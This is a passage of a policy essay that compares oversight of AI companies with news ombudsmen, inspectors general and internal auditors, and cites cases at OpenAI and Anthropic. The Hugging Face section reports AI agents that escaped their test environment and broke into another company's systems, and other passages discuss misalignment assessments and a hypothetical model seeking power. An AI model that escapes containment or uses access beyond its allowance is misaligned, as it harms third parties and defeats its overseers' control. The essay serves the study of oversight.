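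European law covers more people than California's. From August 2026, the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act. The directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. It also protects contractors, shareholders and board members, according to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, so a member of an advisory board would have a better claim in the EU than in California.

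The directive does not protect a named safety post either. The AI Act and its code of practice push companies to assign responsibility for serious risks, and OpenAI has given that responsibility in Europe to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. But legal responsibility does not make directors harder to dismiss. Neither the directive nor the AI Act has an equivalent of the Estonian statute that protects the public broadcaster's ombudsman.

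European whistleblowers who go public generally keep their protection only if they first reported the matter and didn't get appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that someone may conceal the evidence. These conditions suit an employee making one serious disclosure, but an ombudsperson's regular reports would seldom meet them, because many would be about mistakes that are neither illegal nor urgent.

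## Case reports: oversight bodies at AI companies under pressure

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice used its strongest power, a formal request to delay models. He said it had asked many other times for information or more data before a final review, which had also delayed a model. Not For Private Gain reports that he said the committee had met no pushback.

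Kolter's testimony in a federal trial is better evidence of the committee's independence in practice than anything in its written terms, but he wasn't a neutral witness. KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial explained that Elon Musk had accused OpenAI's leaders of turning a nonprofit venture into a moneymaking one. Evidence that the nonprofit's committee could delay products would therefore help the defence. The judge dismissed Musk's claims, but the jury had not been asked to assess the committee.

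OpenAI has not published which models the committee delayed, for how long, or over what risk. Kolter's words could describe anything from a two-day wait for a missing test result to a three-month halt over a dangerous capability. The lack of pushback is hard to interpret for the same reason. Managers who accept a short delay without complaint might resist a long one before an important launch, much as Bill Keller helped one public editor of the *New York Times* and stonewalled the next when his own decision was at issue.

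Not For Private Gain found the testimony encouraging and asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee had used its authority. The company's first annual report on its mission, due about a year after its October 2025 restructuring, would be an obvious place to do so. The coalition also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and whether the committee would keep its rights if OpenAI sold shares to the public.

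### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's staff had chances to stop this earlier. Not For Private Gain, drawing largely on OpenAI's own account, reports that on 27 June staff connected suspicious activity with the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI took about a week after the break-in to realise that its own agents were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face made the attack public.

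At the *Washington Post* in 1980, about two dozen people discussed their doubts about Janet Cooke's story without telling the top editors. Outsiders don't know how high up the warnings reached at OpenAI. *Not For Private Gain* could not establish whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier containment failures, or whether the committee played any part in the decisions that followed.

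The committee's power to halt a release would have been little use here, because the damage happened during testing. Even if its unpublished powers reach further, its part-time members would have needed someone to read incident reports the week staff wrote them. The OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and those it announced were for grantmaking and general operations.

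OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the company's investigation of the incident. That is a sensible task for a board committee, but the SSC may itself have missed the events under investigation. Bill Green was in a similar position, since he was already ombudsman when the *Post* printed Cooke's story. At OpenAI, outside groups provided a partial remedy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and Redwood Research, another research group, published their own investigation in late August.

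In the same month OpenAI paused some training and testing, promised new safeguards and began to rewrite its safety framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The SSC may have pressed for these decisions in private or learned of them afterwards. A company can reasonably keep a security weakness secret until it has fixed it, but it is harder to think of a security reason for withholding whether the committee knew about the problem in June.

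Not For Private Gain published these criticisms in September, before the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. His appointment appears to settle the coalition's complaint that the Foundation lacked a second director of its own, but not its questions about staff or its concern about the other directors. The coalition counted six of the ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including two who joined in July and run companies that are OpenAI customers. Most of the people who could replace a troublesome committee member therefore had some business reason to stay on good terms with the company.

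### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

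OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that on 9 October the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. It published no details.

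Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she said, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

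OpenAI and the researchers could both be telling the truth about much of this. A company may honestly object to how an employee shared information, while the employee honestly regards the sharing as safety work. They disagree mainly about whether the rules were clear when the three people acted. OpenAI maintains that they were. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its policies as it went. An independent person could settle much of the disagreement by comparing the dates of the policies with the dates of the messages, but no one independent is known to have done so.

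*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is an open letter of 8 October to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. The researchers wrote that the way OpenAI had handled and communicated the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly. They did not ask for their jobs back, but urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to keep its models open to monitoring, and to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety groups.

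None of the three bodies seems to have answered in public. The replies in the press came from the company. The bodies may well have answered privately, and a board committee would have legal reasons to be careful about discussing former employees. But colleagues frightened by the dismissals would not have seen a private answer, so it would not have reassured them.

The claim about fear is plausible but hard to test. The three researchers had just lost their jobs, so they were not impartial judges of the mood among remaining staff, and frightened employees are unlikely to admit their fear to a reporter. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier, had already made a similar complaint. He told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AI's risks, and of the communications and lobbying teams' growing influence over what was fit to publish. His account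 is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of a company where people could disagree openly until the week of the dismissals, but safety staff may have had very different experiences in different teams and years.

Some evidence, however, suggests that OpenAI does not dismiss people simply for holding inconvenient views on safety. The letter mentions a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that 394 OpenAI employees had signed. The researchers did not allege that the company had punished anyone for signing it, although the petition would have identified many employees with such views. The risk of dismissal may be greater for employees who deal with outsiders, because that contact can later look like mishandling information.

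Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR or restrict auditors' access. The company included METR in its November pilot, but the pilot's limits on talking to staff confirmed their worry about access.

The three were researchers, not ombudsmen. Nobody is known to have promised them a fixed term, limits on the grounds for dismissal or a right to publish, so the case can't show whether such promises would hold at an AI company. Nor does it establish retaliation, for which the evidence is much weaker than at *Stars and Stripes*. It does show that employees who believed a dismissal had damaged safety had no recognised way to get an independent finding on it, and ended up posting a letter online. The Safety Advisory Group would have been badly placed to help them because the leadership appoints its members. The SSC was better placed because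 it can require reports from the company. It could have asked for the file without taking the researchers' side.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside evaluators at METR have read Anthropic's private evidence and published their conclusions. Anthropic's own Risk Reports assess how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. The report published in August 2026 covers February to July of that year and is 186 pages long.

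*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting on aims that their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its automated filtering relevant to chemical and biological weapons. So a company can publish embarrassing facts about itself without an ombudsman to force it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review of the misalignment assessment, written by Claude, the company's own model. This review is interesting but no substitute for one by an outside reviewer.

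METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

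METR's reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples led them to believe that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR shared this conclusion with outsiders without revealing the examples. It is probably the most valuable finding in the review, because no reader of the public version could have reached it.

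METR's formal right to publish was weak, because Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all their conclusions. Richard Chacón was in much the same position at the *Boston Globe*. Outsiders may never learn that a company has used a veto, so the published review shows that Anthropic tolerated this criticism but not how it would treat a harsher review. This review also took fairly little work, since METR based it only on the internal report.

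In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. By Anthropic's standard, an evaluator should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

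METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access. Anthropic could still redact anything that was not already public, but METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether a finding depended heavily on it. METR used that right to report that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

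METR had a stronger right to publish in November than in October, yet readers saw less of the evidence behind its conclusions, probably because METR had seen much more material that there was reason to withhold. According to METR, Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. That is a respectable reason for secrecy, but the same redactions could also hide facts that were merely embarrassing, and readers have to trust METR to tell the two apart.

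Companies do not always redact heavily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions that METR noted in the report, the four companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. However, METR studied different questions in that pilot, and the answers may have been less useful to a competitor.

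The right to disclose redactions resembles what Byron Calame did when he reported that his editors would not answer 28 questions. It prevents a company from passing off a partial account as complete, though it doesn't produce the missing information. It also gives the company a reason to redact less, since every large redaction is itself reported.

Anthropic's redactions did not stop METR from publishing its main conclusions, some of which were awkward for the company. News coverage focused on METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for slower progress. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) is a typical headline. The finding is a weaker test of Anthropic's tolerance for awkward findings than it looks, because the company began presenting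 itself to investors five days later, and some of them may have been pleased that development had sped up.

A second METR document from the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was a tougher test. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR was using Anthropic's threshold much as an ombudsman uses a newspaper's code. The disagreement matters because Anthropic wrote the threshold, had revised its threshold for automated AI research since the previous Risk Report, and would otherwise have been the only judge of whether its models had reached the early-warning threshold.

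METR's criticism has had some effect on what Anthropic publishes. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February Risk Report and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR then issued an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. Most ombudsmen could not point to such a direct effect, although improving the argument in a report does not necessarily make the model safer.

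Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic's staff and too dependent on access that the company can revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

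METR's reviews of October and November came out after Gyges wrote, and they are decent evidence against the view that METR is too friendly to criticise Anthropic. Friendship can still affect how hard a reviewer looks, and a reader would not see the questions that METR chose not to ask. The point about revocable access is stronger, and METR's good conduct does not answer it. Anthropic granted the access voluntarily, so the arrangement will not be properly tested until METR reaches a conclusion that threatens a major release or a large amount of money.

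### Google, Axon and OpenAI's board in 2023

Technology companies had already set up outside ethics boards, with poor results. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council to advise it on AI ethics. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council after little more than a week, before it had met, and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

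The council never gave advice, so its fate reveals little about whether Google would have listened. It does show how easily a company can abolish a board that has no charter and no defenders. The pressure came from staff, not from managers who resented criticism. An oversight body therefore needs the confidence of employees as well as protection from executives.

The ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, lasted longer and achieved more. In 2019 it recommended against face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 it voted eight to four against a limited trial of police drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser-carrying drones for schools. The board objected publicly. Within days Axon paused the project, and nine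 members, a majority of the board, resigned with a joint public statement.

Axon's board could not stop the announcement, but it could tell the public that the company had gone ahead against its advice. That publicity probably contributed to the pause, though many others also attacked the plan. Resigning let members publicize their objection, but an adviser can do that only once, and those who left no longer had a say in what Axon built. The company later formed a new advisory council.

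OpenAI's board had far more power in November 2023 than either of these groups. It controlled the company through the nonprofit, and on 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days. Three of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. Fortune described them as the ones who had focused on the safety of advanced AI.

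The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but almost nobody whose cooperation they needed accepted the decision. Their failure to explain it must have made this worse. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation without details, while their own shares were at stake. A fuller statement might not have saved the directors, because many employees would have sided with Altman anyway. A law firm later reviewed the affair for a new board. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm blamed a breakdown of trust and found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. The case is therefore better evidence about the limits of a board's power than about what happens when a board tries to stop a dangerous model.

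OpenAI set up the SSC in May 2024, weeks after Altman had dismantled the company's team on long-term AI safety, and Altman led the committee himself (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). A committee led by the chief executive could hardly have acted as a check on him. Altman left it that September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*), and Kolter became its chair.

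## Theory: how far evidence from newspapers applies to AI companies

No frontier AI company is known to have appointed a safety ombudsperson, so predictions about the role have to be based on similar roles elsewhere. News ombudsmen are a reasonable comparison because they are paid by the organisation they criticise, as a safety ombudsperson would be. They also depend on its staff and records to find out what happened, and they can make it look accountable without changing what it does.

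These similarities explain much of what went wrong at news organisations. The Pentagon could dismiss Jacqueline Smith because it employed her. Two executives at the *New York Times* could stall Byron Calame because they had the information he needed. Paramount could tell a regulator that CBS News had an ombudsman, although he published nothing. The same things could happen at an employer outside journalism.

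AI companies have shown signs of the same problems. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, pointed out that OpenAI's board relied on internal safety groups to learn when to step in, while the chief executive controlled who sat on those groups. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, expected the first company with such a function to get most of the public-relations benefits. Although he was arguing for internal audit, he also noted a worry among researchers that being seen to have an audit can matter more to an organisation's legitimacy than what the audit contains.

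The record of news ombudsmen provides fairly good evidence of how an employer can choose a compliant critic, ignore an awkward one or abolish the post. But because nobody has established that ombudsmen made newspapers more accurate, it provides almost no evidence that an internal critic would make AI models safer.

### Unreleased models and irreversible releases

Anyone can read a newspaper and complain about it, but outsiders cannot examine a model that a company is still using only internally. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that external checks largely did not cover the risks of such internal use. METR has since studied AI agents used inside several companies, but only with those companies' cooperation.

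This difference strengthens the case for independence. Arthur Sulzberger could argue that online readers would notice the *Times*'s mistakes without a public editor. An unreleased model has no outside users to do the same, so if insiders keep quiet, probably nobody else will report a problem. But it also makes the newspaper record less encouraging, because Bill Green, Daniel Okrent and Calame all investigated failures that someone else had exposed, and a safety ombudsperson would often have to find the failure first.

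A newspaper can print a correction the next day, but an AI company may be unable to undo a release. Schuett explains that a developer cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once it has published them. Thieves might also steal the weights before any release. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can still restrict or withdraw it, but this does not reverse harm already done.

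Newspapers, like AI companies, can do irreversible harm. The *Florida Times-Union* could not take back a murdered man's address after printing it. But a dangerous model could harm far more people, so waiting for complaints is a much worse plan for an AI company than for a newspaper.

The slow pace of an ombudsman's work is also a problem. The Dutch public broadcaster's ombudsman normally finishes an investigation within three months. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major AI models came out roughly every 110 days, so an investigator who started on the day of a release and took the full three months would finish shortly before the next release.

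All this weakens the case for copying the ombudsman's usual procedure but gives more reason to make the role independent, because anyone who has to judge a model before release will do so when managers most want a favourable answer.

### Secrets, money and governments

A news ombudsman can usually publish a finding in full because the disputed story is already public. But some safety findings at an AI company would be dangerous to publish, such as a working method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon. Schuett makes the general point that spreading highly sensitive information can itself be harmful.

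This weakens the case for relying on publicity, which was often the only power an ombudsman had. It also makes independence in deciding what to withhold more important, because readers cannot check redactions themselves, as METR's reviews of Anthropic showed.

The need for secrecy is easy to exaggerate, though. A method for attacking a model may have to stay secret, but the fact that managers overruled a safety group usually does not. News ombudsmen mostly reported who knew what and who made the decisions, and a safety ombudsperson could often do the same without helping an attacker.

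AI companies also have far more money at stake than newspapers. Ombudsmen defended their salaries by citing the cost of a libel suit, which is tiny by comparison. Pausing a frontier model would be extremely expensive, and Schuett thinks this gives the people involved a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are adequate. An AI company therefore needs an independent critic more than a newspaper does, but it would probably tolerate less criticism than the newspaper record suggests.

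An ombudsman's salary would hardly matter to a frontier AI company, though it mattered to many newspapers. Shareholders might also welcome a critic who prevents expensive mistakes. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made errors in a public demonstration, according to Schuett. But shareholders have less reason to welcome a critic who delays a profitable model because of a danger that would fall mostly on other people.

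A safety ombudsperson needs less independence from government than news ombudsmen were meant to have, though no less independence in other respects. Sunderland wants to keep governments out to protect the freedom of the press, but this reason applies much less to an AI company. A law could therefore protect the post by stopping the company's managers from abolishing it.

An AI company's critic could still face some political pressure of the kind that surrounded the CBS News post. Governments buy AI systems and may want them quickly, and officials may care how a popular chatbot answers political questions. The critic would therefore need some protection from officials as well as from managers.

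### Confidential advice from an organisational ombuds

Universities and other large organisations often have an organisational ombuds, who works confidentially rather than writing a published column. The International Ombudsman Association's *What Do Organizational Ombuds Do* describes a senior manager whom the employer designates as an independent neutral and who reports to the highest possible level. Under UC Santa Cruz's *Standards of Practice*, which follow the profession's international principles, ombuds keep no permanent records about the people who consult them. They share nothing outside their office without permission, unless they determine there is an imminent threat of serious harm.

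This fills a gap in the newspaper record. Some reporters doubted Janet Cooke's story but had no proof, and an ombuds could have helped one of them decide how to raise the matter. Employees may find it easier to take a vague suspicion to someone who cannot publish it, especially at a company that has recently fired safety researchers over how they handled information.

But an ombuds does not take sides and so could not rule that a company had broken its safety framework. An ombuds also keeps no permanent records, so it would be hard to show later that several employees had given the same warning. The exception to confidentiality for imminent harm suits a threat of violence much better than a model that might help a terrorist a year after its release.

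The ombuds also depends on the employer. An earlier version of the International Ombudsman Association's professional standards gave the ombuds sole discretion over whether and how to act on a concern, but had senior management approve the office's charter. In February 2026 the American Bar Association urged US states to adopt a model law on organisational ombuds, which has no force until a state enacts it.

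### Internal auditors who report to the board

Internal auditors write up their findings for the company's directors, not for the public. Schuett uses the term for a team that checks whether a company's risk management works. The team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee.

Schuett places internal audit in a common scheme called the Three Lines Model. The first line is the people who make and supply the product, and they are responsible for its risks. The second line, such as a compliance or security team, supports them and challenges their decisions. Internal audit is the third line and assesses the work of the other two. For example, if the chief risk officer told the board that a model's risk was low, the head of internal audit would tell the board how far to trust the method behind that rating.

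Directors need this help because most of them work part-time and rely on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. At OpenAI, internal auditors who read incident reports could have made sure that the Safety and Security Committee heard about the containment failures before the Hugging Face break-in.

In Schuett's examples, auditors could look for dangerous capabilities the company had never tested for. They could sit in on discussions of test results, since the people who build a model often test it too and may play down bad news. They could also find out whether the company was following its safety framework in substance or only as a formality, by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents.

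He would also let whistleblowers go to the auditors. He imagines an engineer who believes a model is showing early signs of seeking power. The engineer's research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire anyone who objects. The engineer could tell the auditors without taking secrets outside the company, and the auditors could take the case to the board.

According to Gomez and colleagues, auditors can examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and incident response), or the company's decision-making. Findings about models are the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Gomez and colleagues favour employing a head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists, because the company can then give different people different levels of access to its secrets.

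The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, already requires companies to assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage systemic risks and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Companies can choose whether insiders or outsiders do the work.

The evidence that internal audit works is better than the evidence for ombudsmen, but it has a similar weakness. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger financial controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may invest more in their auditors, which could explain part of the association. He also cites research on how hard it is for auditors to stay independent of senior managers, who can influence them informally. When he wrote, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function that could be studied.

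Internal auditors report privately to the board. They can correct a board that has been misled, but they are much less useful when the board knows the facts and agrees with the managers. The CBS ombudsman also reported privately and had the same limitation.

### What happened to the inspectors general

Inspectors general work inside US federal departments, where they have an insider's access and look for fraud, waste and misconduct. They report both to the head of the department and to Congress, which set up the system in 1978, after the Watergate scandal.

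The president can remove an inspector general for almost any reason but has to explain the decision to Congress first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025), a 2008 law introduced 30 days' notice, and since 2022 the notice has had to contain a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". Yale Journal on Regulation's *Congress's Anti-Removal Power in Action* explains that this gives Congress information it can use to respond but does not limit the grounds for removal.

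Custom also protected inspectors general. Ronald Reagan removed all 15 when he took office in 1981, but members of both parties objected, and he renominated five. From then until 2025, inspectors general kept their posts whenever a new president took over.

On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Donald Trump removed more than a dozen inspectors general in a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". Congress had not received the required 30 days' notice or specific reasons, and Senators Grassley, a Republican, and Durbin, a Democrat, complained about this in a letter to him.

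Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes concluded that Trump had violated the law but refused to reinstate them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025), she wrote that their "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm." The Washington Times (2025) reported that she also said Trump could dismiss them again by following the correct procedure. She did not decide whether they could receive back pay. The case was still open in July 2026, when she told both sides to prepare for the next round of motions, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

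The ruling suggests that a right to notice gives little protection in court, because the judge measured the loss by the length of the notice. The rule still had some use before 2025, since presidents notified Congress of removals in 2009, 2020 and 2024, and members could at least object. Like Smith's reporting line to Congress at *Stars and Stripes*, the rule helped only when the president cared how Congress would react and Congress was willing to act.

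Some evidence suggests that oversight weakened after the removals. Newhouse (2026), in *Who watches the watchdogs?*, reported that the administration had dismissed nearly 20 inspectors general and held up funding for their council. Katz and Alms (2026), in *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, reported that inspectors general at cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than was usual for those months between 2020 and 2024. They also reported that the new inspector general for veterans affairs had been a senior adviser to the secretary whose department she now oversees. Other changes in government could account for some of the fall in audits and reports.

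The courts have also undercut one model for AI companies. Caputo had proposed protecting OpenAI's internal safety groups much as Congress protected independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, including by limiting the removal of their members. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not require the president to have cause to remove that commission's members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, however, the Court upheld similar protection for Federal Reserve governors.

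This weakens Caputo's proposal less than it might seem to, because the court relied on the president's constitutional power over the executive branch, and a chief executive has no such power over a company. A company can sign a contract that limits whom its managers may dismiss, and a court can award damages if the company breaks it.

### Outside auditors and regulators

If employers can get round so many protections, it may be better to give oversight to people they do not employ. Just Security's *Should Inspectors General Be Moved to the Legislative Branch* considers a similar change for the US government. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit called AVERI to promote external audits of AI companies. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), he says that companies "kind of write their own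 rules" on safety testing.

AVERI does not conduct audits itself. Brundage expects demand for audits to come from business customers, insurers, investors or new laws. A paper published when AVERI launched in January 2026 proposed four levels of assurance. At the first level, outsiders test a model with limited access, roughly as they already did. The fourth level would be strong enough to support an international treaty.

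An outside auditor has an advantage over an ombudsman because the company does not control the auditor's career, though it may control the auditor's next contract if it pays for the audit. Qualified people are also scarce, and AI companies often hire them away with generous offers. An auditor who hopes for such an offer is in much the same position as an ombudsman who hopes to return to the newsroom.

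The main reply to Brundage is that outside auditors depend on insiders for information. They can examine only what the company gives them, and they may not know what else to request. More thorough audits depend on insiders even more, since they require more access to staff and records. Gomez and colleagues warn that such access also increases the risk of leaks, which gives a company a defensible reason to refuse it. METR's reviews show that outsiders can publish serious criticism, but the companies could withdraw METR's access.

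A law giving regulators a right to any document they asked for would remove much of the company's control, and it is the best answer to the objection. But someone would still have to tell the regulator which document mattered. Before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, an outside inspector would have had little reason to ask about the test that OpenAI's staff had already linked to suspicious activity.

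Supporters of internal oversight mostly accept that it is not enough. Schuett and Caputo both think AI companies will also need external regulation. But companies might use an internal critic as an argument against regulation. Caputo recalls that supporters of self-regulation helped defeat SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A safety ombudsperson who did good work could still leave the public worse off if the appointment persuaded legislators that no regulator was needed.

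Australian broadcasting shows how internal investigators and a regulator can work together. Sunderland explains that the regulator there does not investigate a complaint until the broadcaster's own process has considered it. If the regulator then finds that a commercial broadcaster broke the rules, it can in extreme cases take away the broadcaster's licence, which gives the broadcaster a good reason to take the result of its internal investigation seriously. An AI regulator would need to be able to step in sooner, because a company could release a dangerous model while the internal investigation was still under way.

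## Terms of office an AI safety ombudsperson or advisory board would need

Several people have proposed parts of a safety ombudsperson's job, though apparently nobody has drafted a full contract for one. Their proposals differ mainly on whether the ombudsperson should work inside or outside the company.

### Boards, hotlines and a right to warn

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) distinguishes external boards, which are separate legal entities under contract to a company, from internal boards of company employees. A contract can make an external board's decisions binding, but a company that ignores one is legally liable for breach of contract at most. An internal board gets information more easily, but senior managers or directors can disband it at any time. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to accept a strong external board, because it would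 reduce the company's power.

Thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, approached the problem from the staff's side in June 2024. Their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked companies for four commitments:

- not to forbid or punish criticism about risks
- to provide an anonymous route for concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
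- to let staff raise concerns openly, as long as trade secrets stay protected
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The signatories doubted that special governance structures inside companies could overcome the financial incentive to avoid oversight, so they might well doubt an ombudsperson too. But the independent organisation they wanted would need much the same protections. One signatory, Saunders, suggests in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that such an organisation could announce, without giving details, that it had received concerns and thought a company was behaving irresponsibly on some issue.

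Three months after the letter, Kevin Frazier proposed a hotline modelled on ombudspersons (Frazier, 2024, *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline*, MIT Technology Review). He later argued for one that would serve state attorneys general (Frazier, 2026, *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI*). A hotline gives a worried employee someone to call, but the person who answers usually can't demand test records or question a manager.

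In the closest recent proposal, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent evaluators work inside the company, with continuous access similar to that of staff, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to this kind of ongoing access in September (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). By November the work had begun, and he wanted legislation to include embedded evaluators (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). So at least one company will accept a critic with inside access. The access is still voluntary, although Fortune's headline called it "permanent" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

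Most companies promise much less in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published safety frameworks on independent oversight. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for a board committee responsible for AI safety. Microsoft had the highest score for independent internal review, at 50%. These scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, and their actual arrangements could be better or worse.

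No AI company appears to have tried a full set of protections for an internal critic, so any draft contract has to rely on inference from other cases. Some of the clauses proposed below address problems that news ombudsmen had. Specific periods, such as a five-year term or a three-day review, are matters of judgement, and no study supports them.

### Appointment and tenure

Both outsiders and newsroom veterans have done the ombudsman's job well, so the press record gives little guidance on whether to hire an outsider. It gives a little more on who should make the appointment. Paramount chose a CBS News ombudsman who had already worked with its incoming president. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee could pick the first members of an ethics board, and Caputo wanted directors to ratify appointments to OpenAI's internal safety groups. For a safety ombudsperson, outsiders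 could draw up a shortlist, and the directors who oversee safety would choose from it.

The ombudsperson should serve one nonrenewable term of about five years. Daniel Okrent fixed his leaving date because readers could doubt a critic who hoped to stay. This is a good reason, but there is little evidence for it, because nobody seems to have compared ombudsmen with renewable and nonrenewable terms. The term should still be long enough to learn the job. Caputo thought yearly rotation left OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group little chance to build institutional memory.

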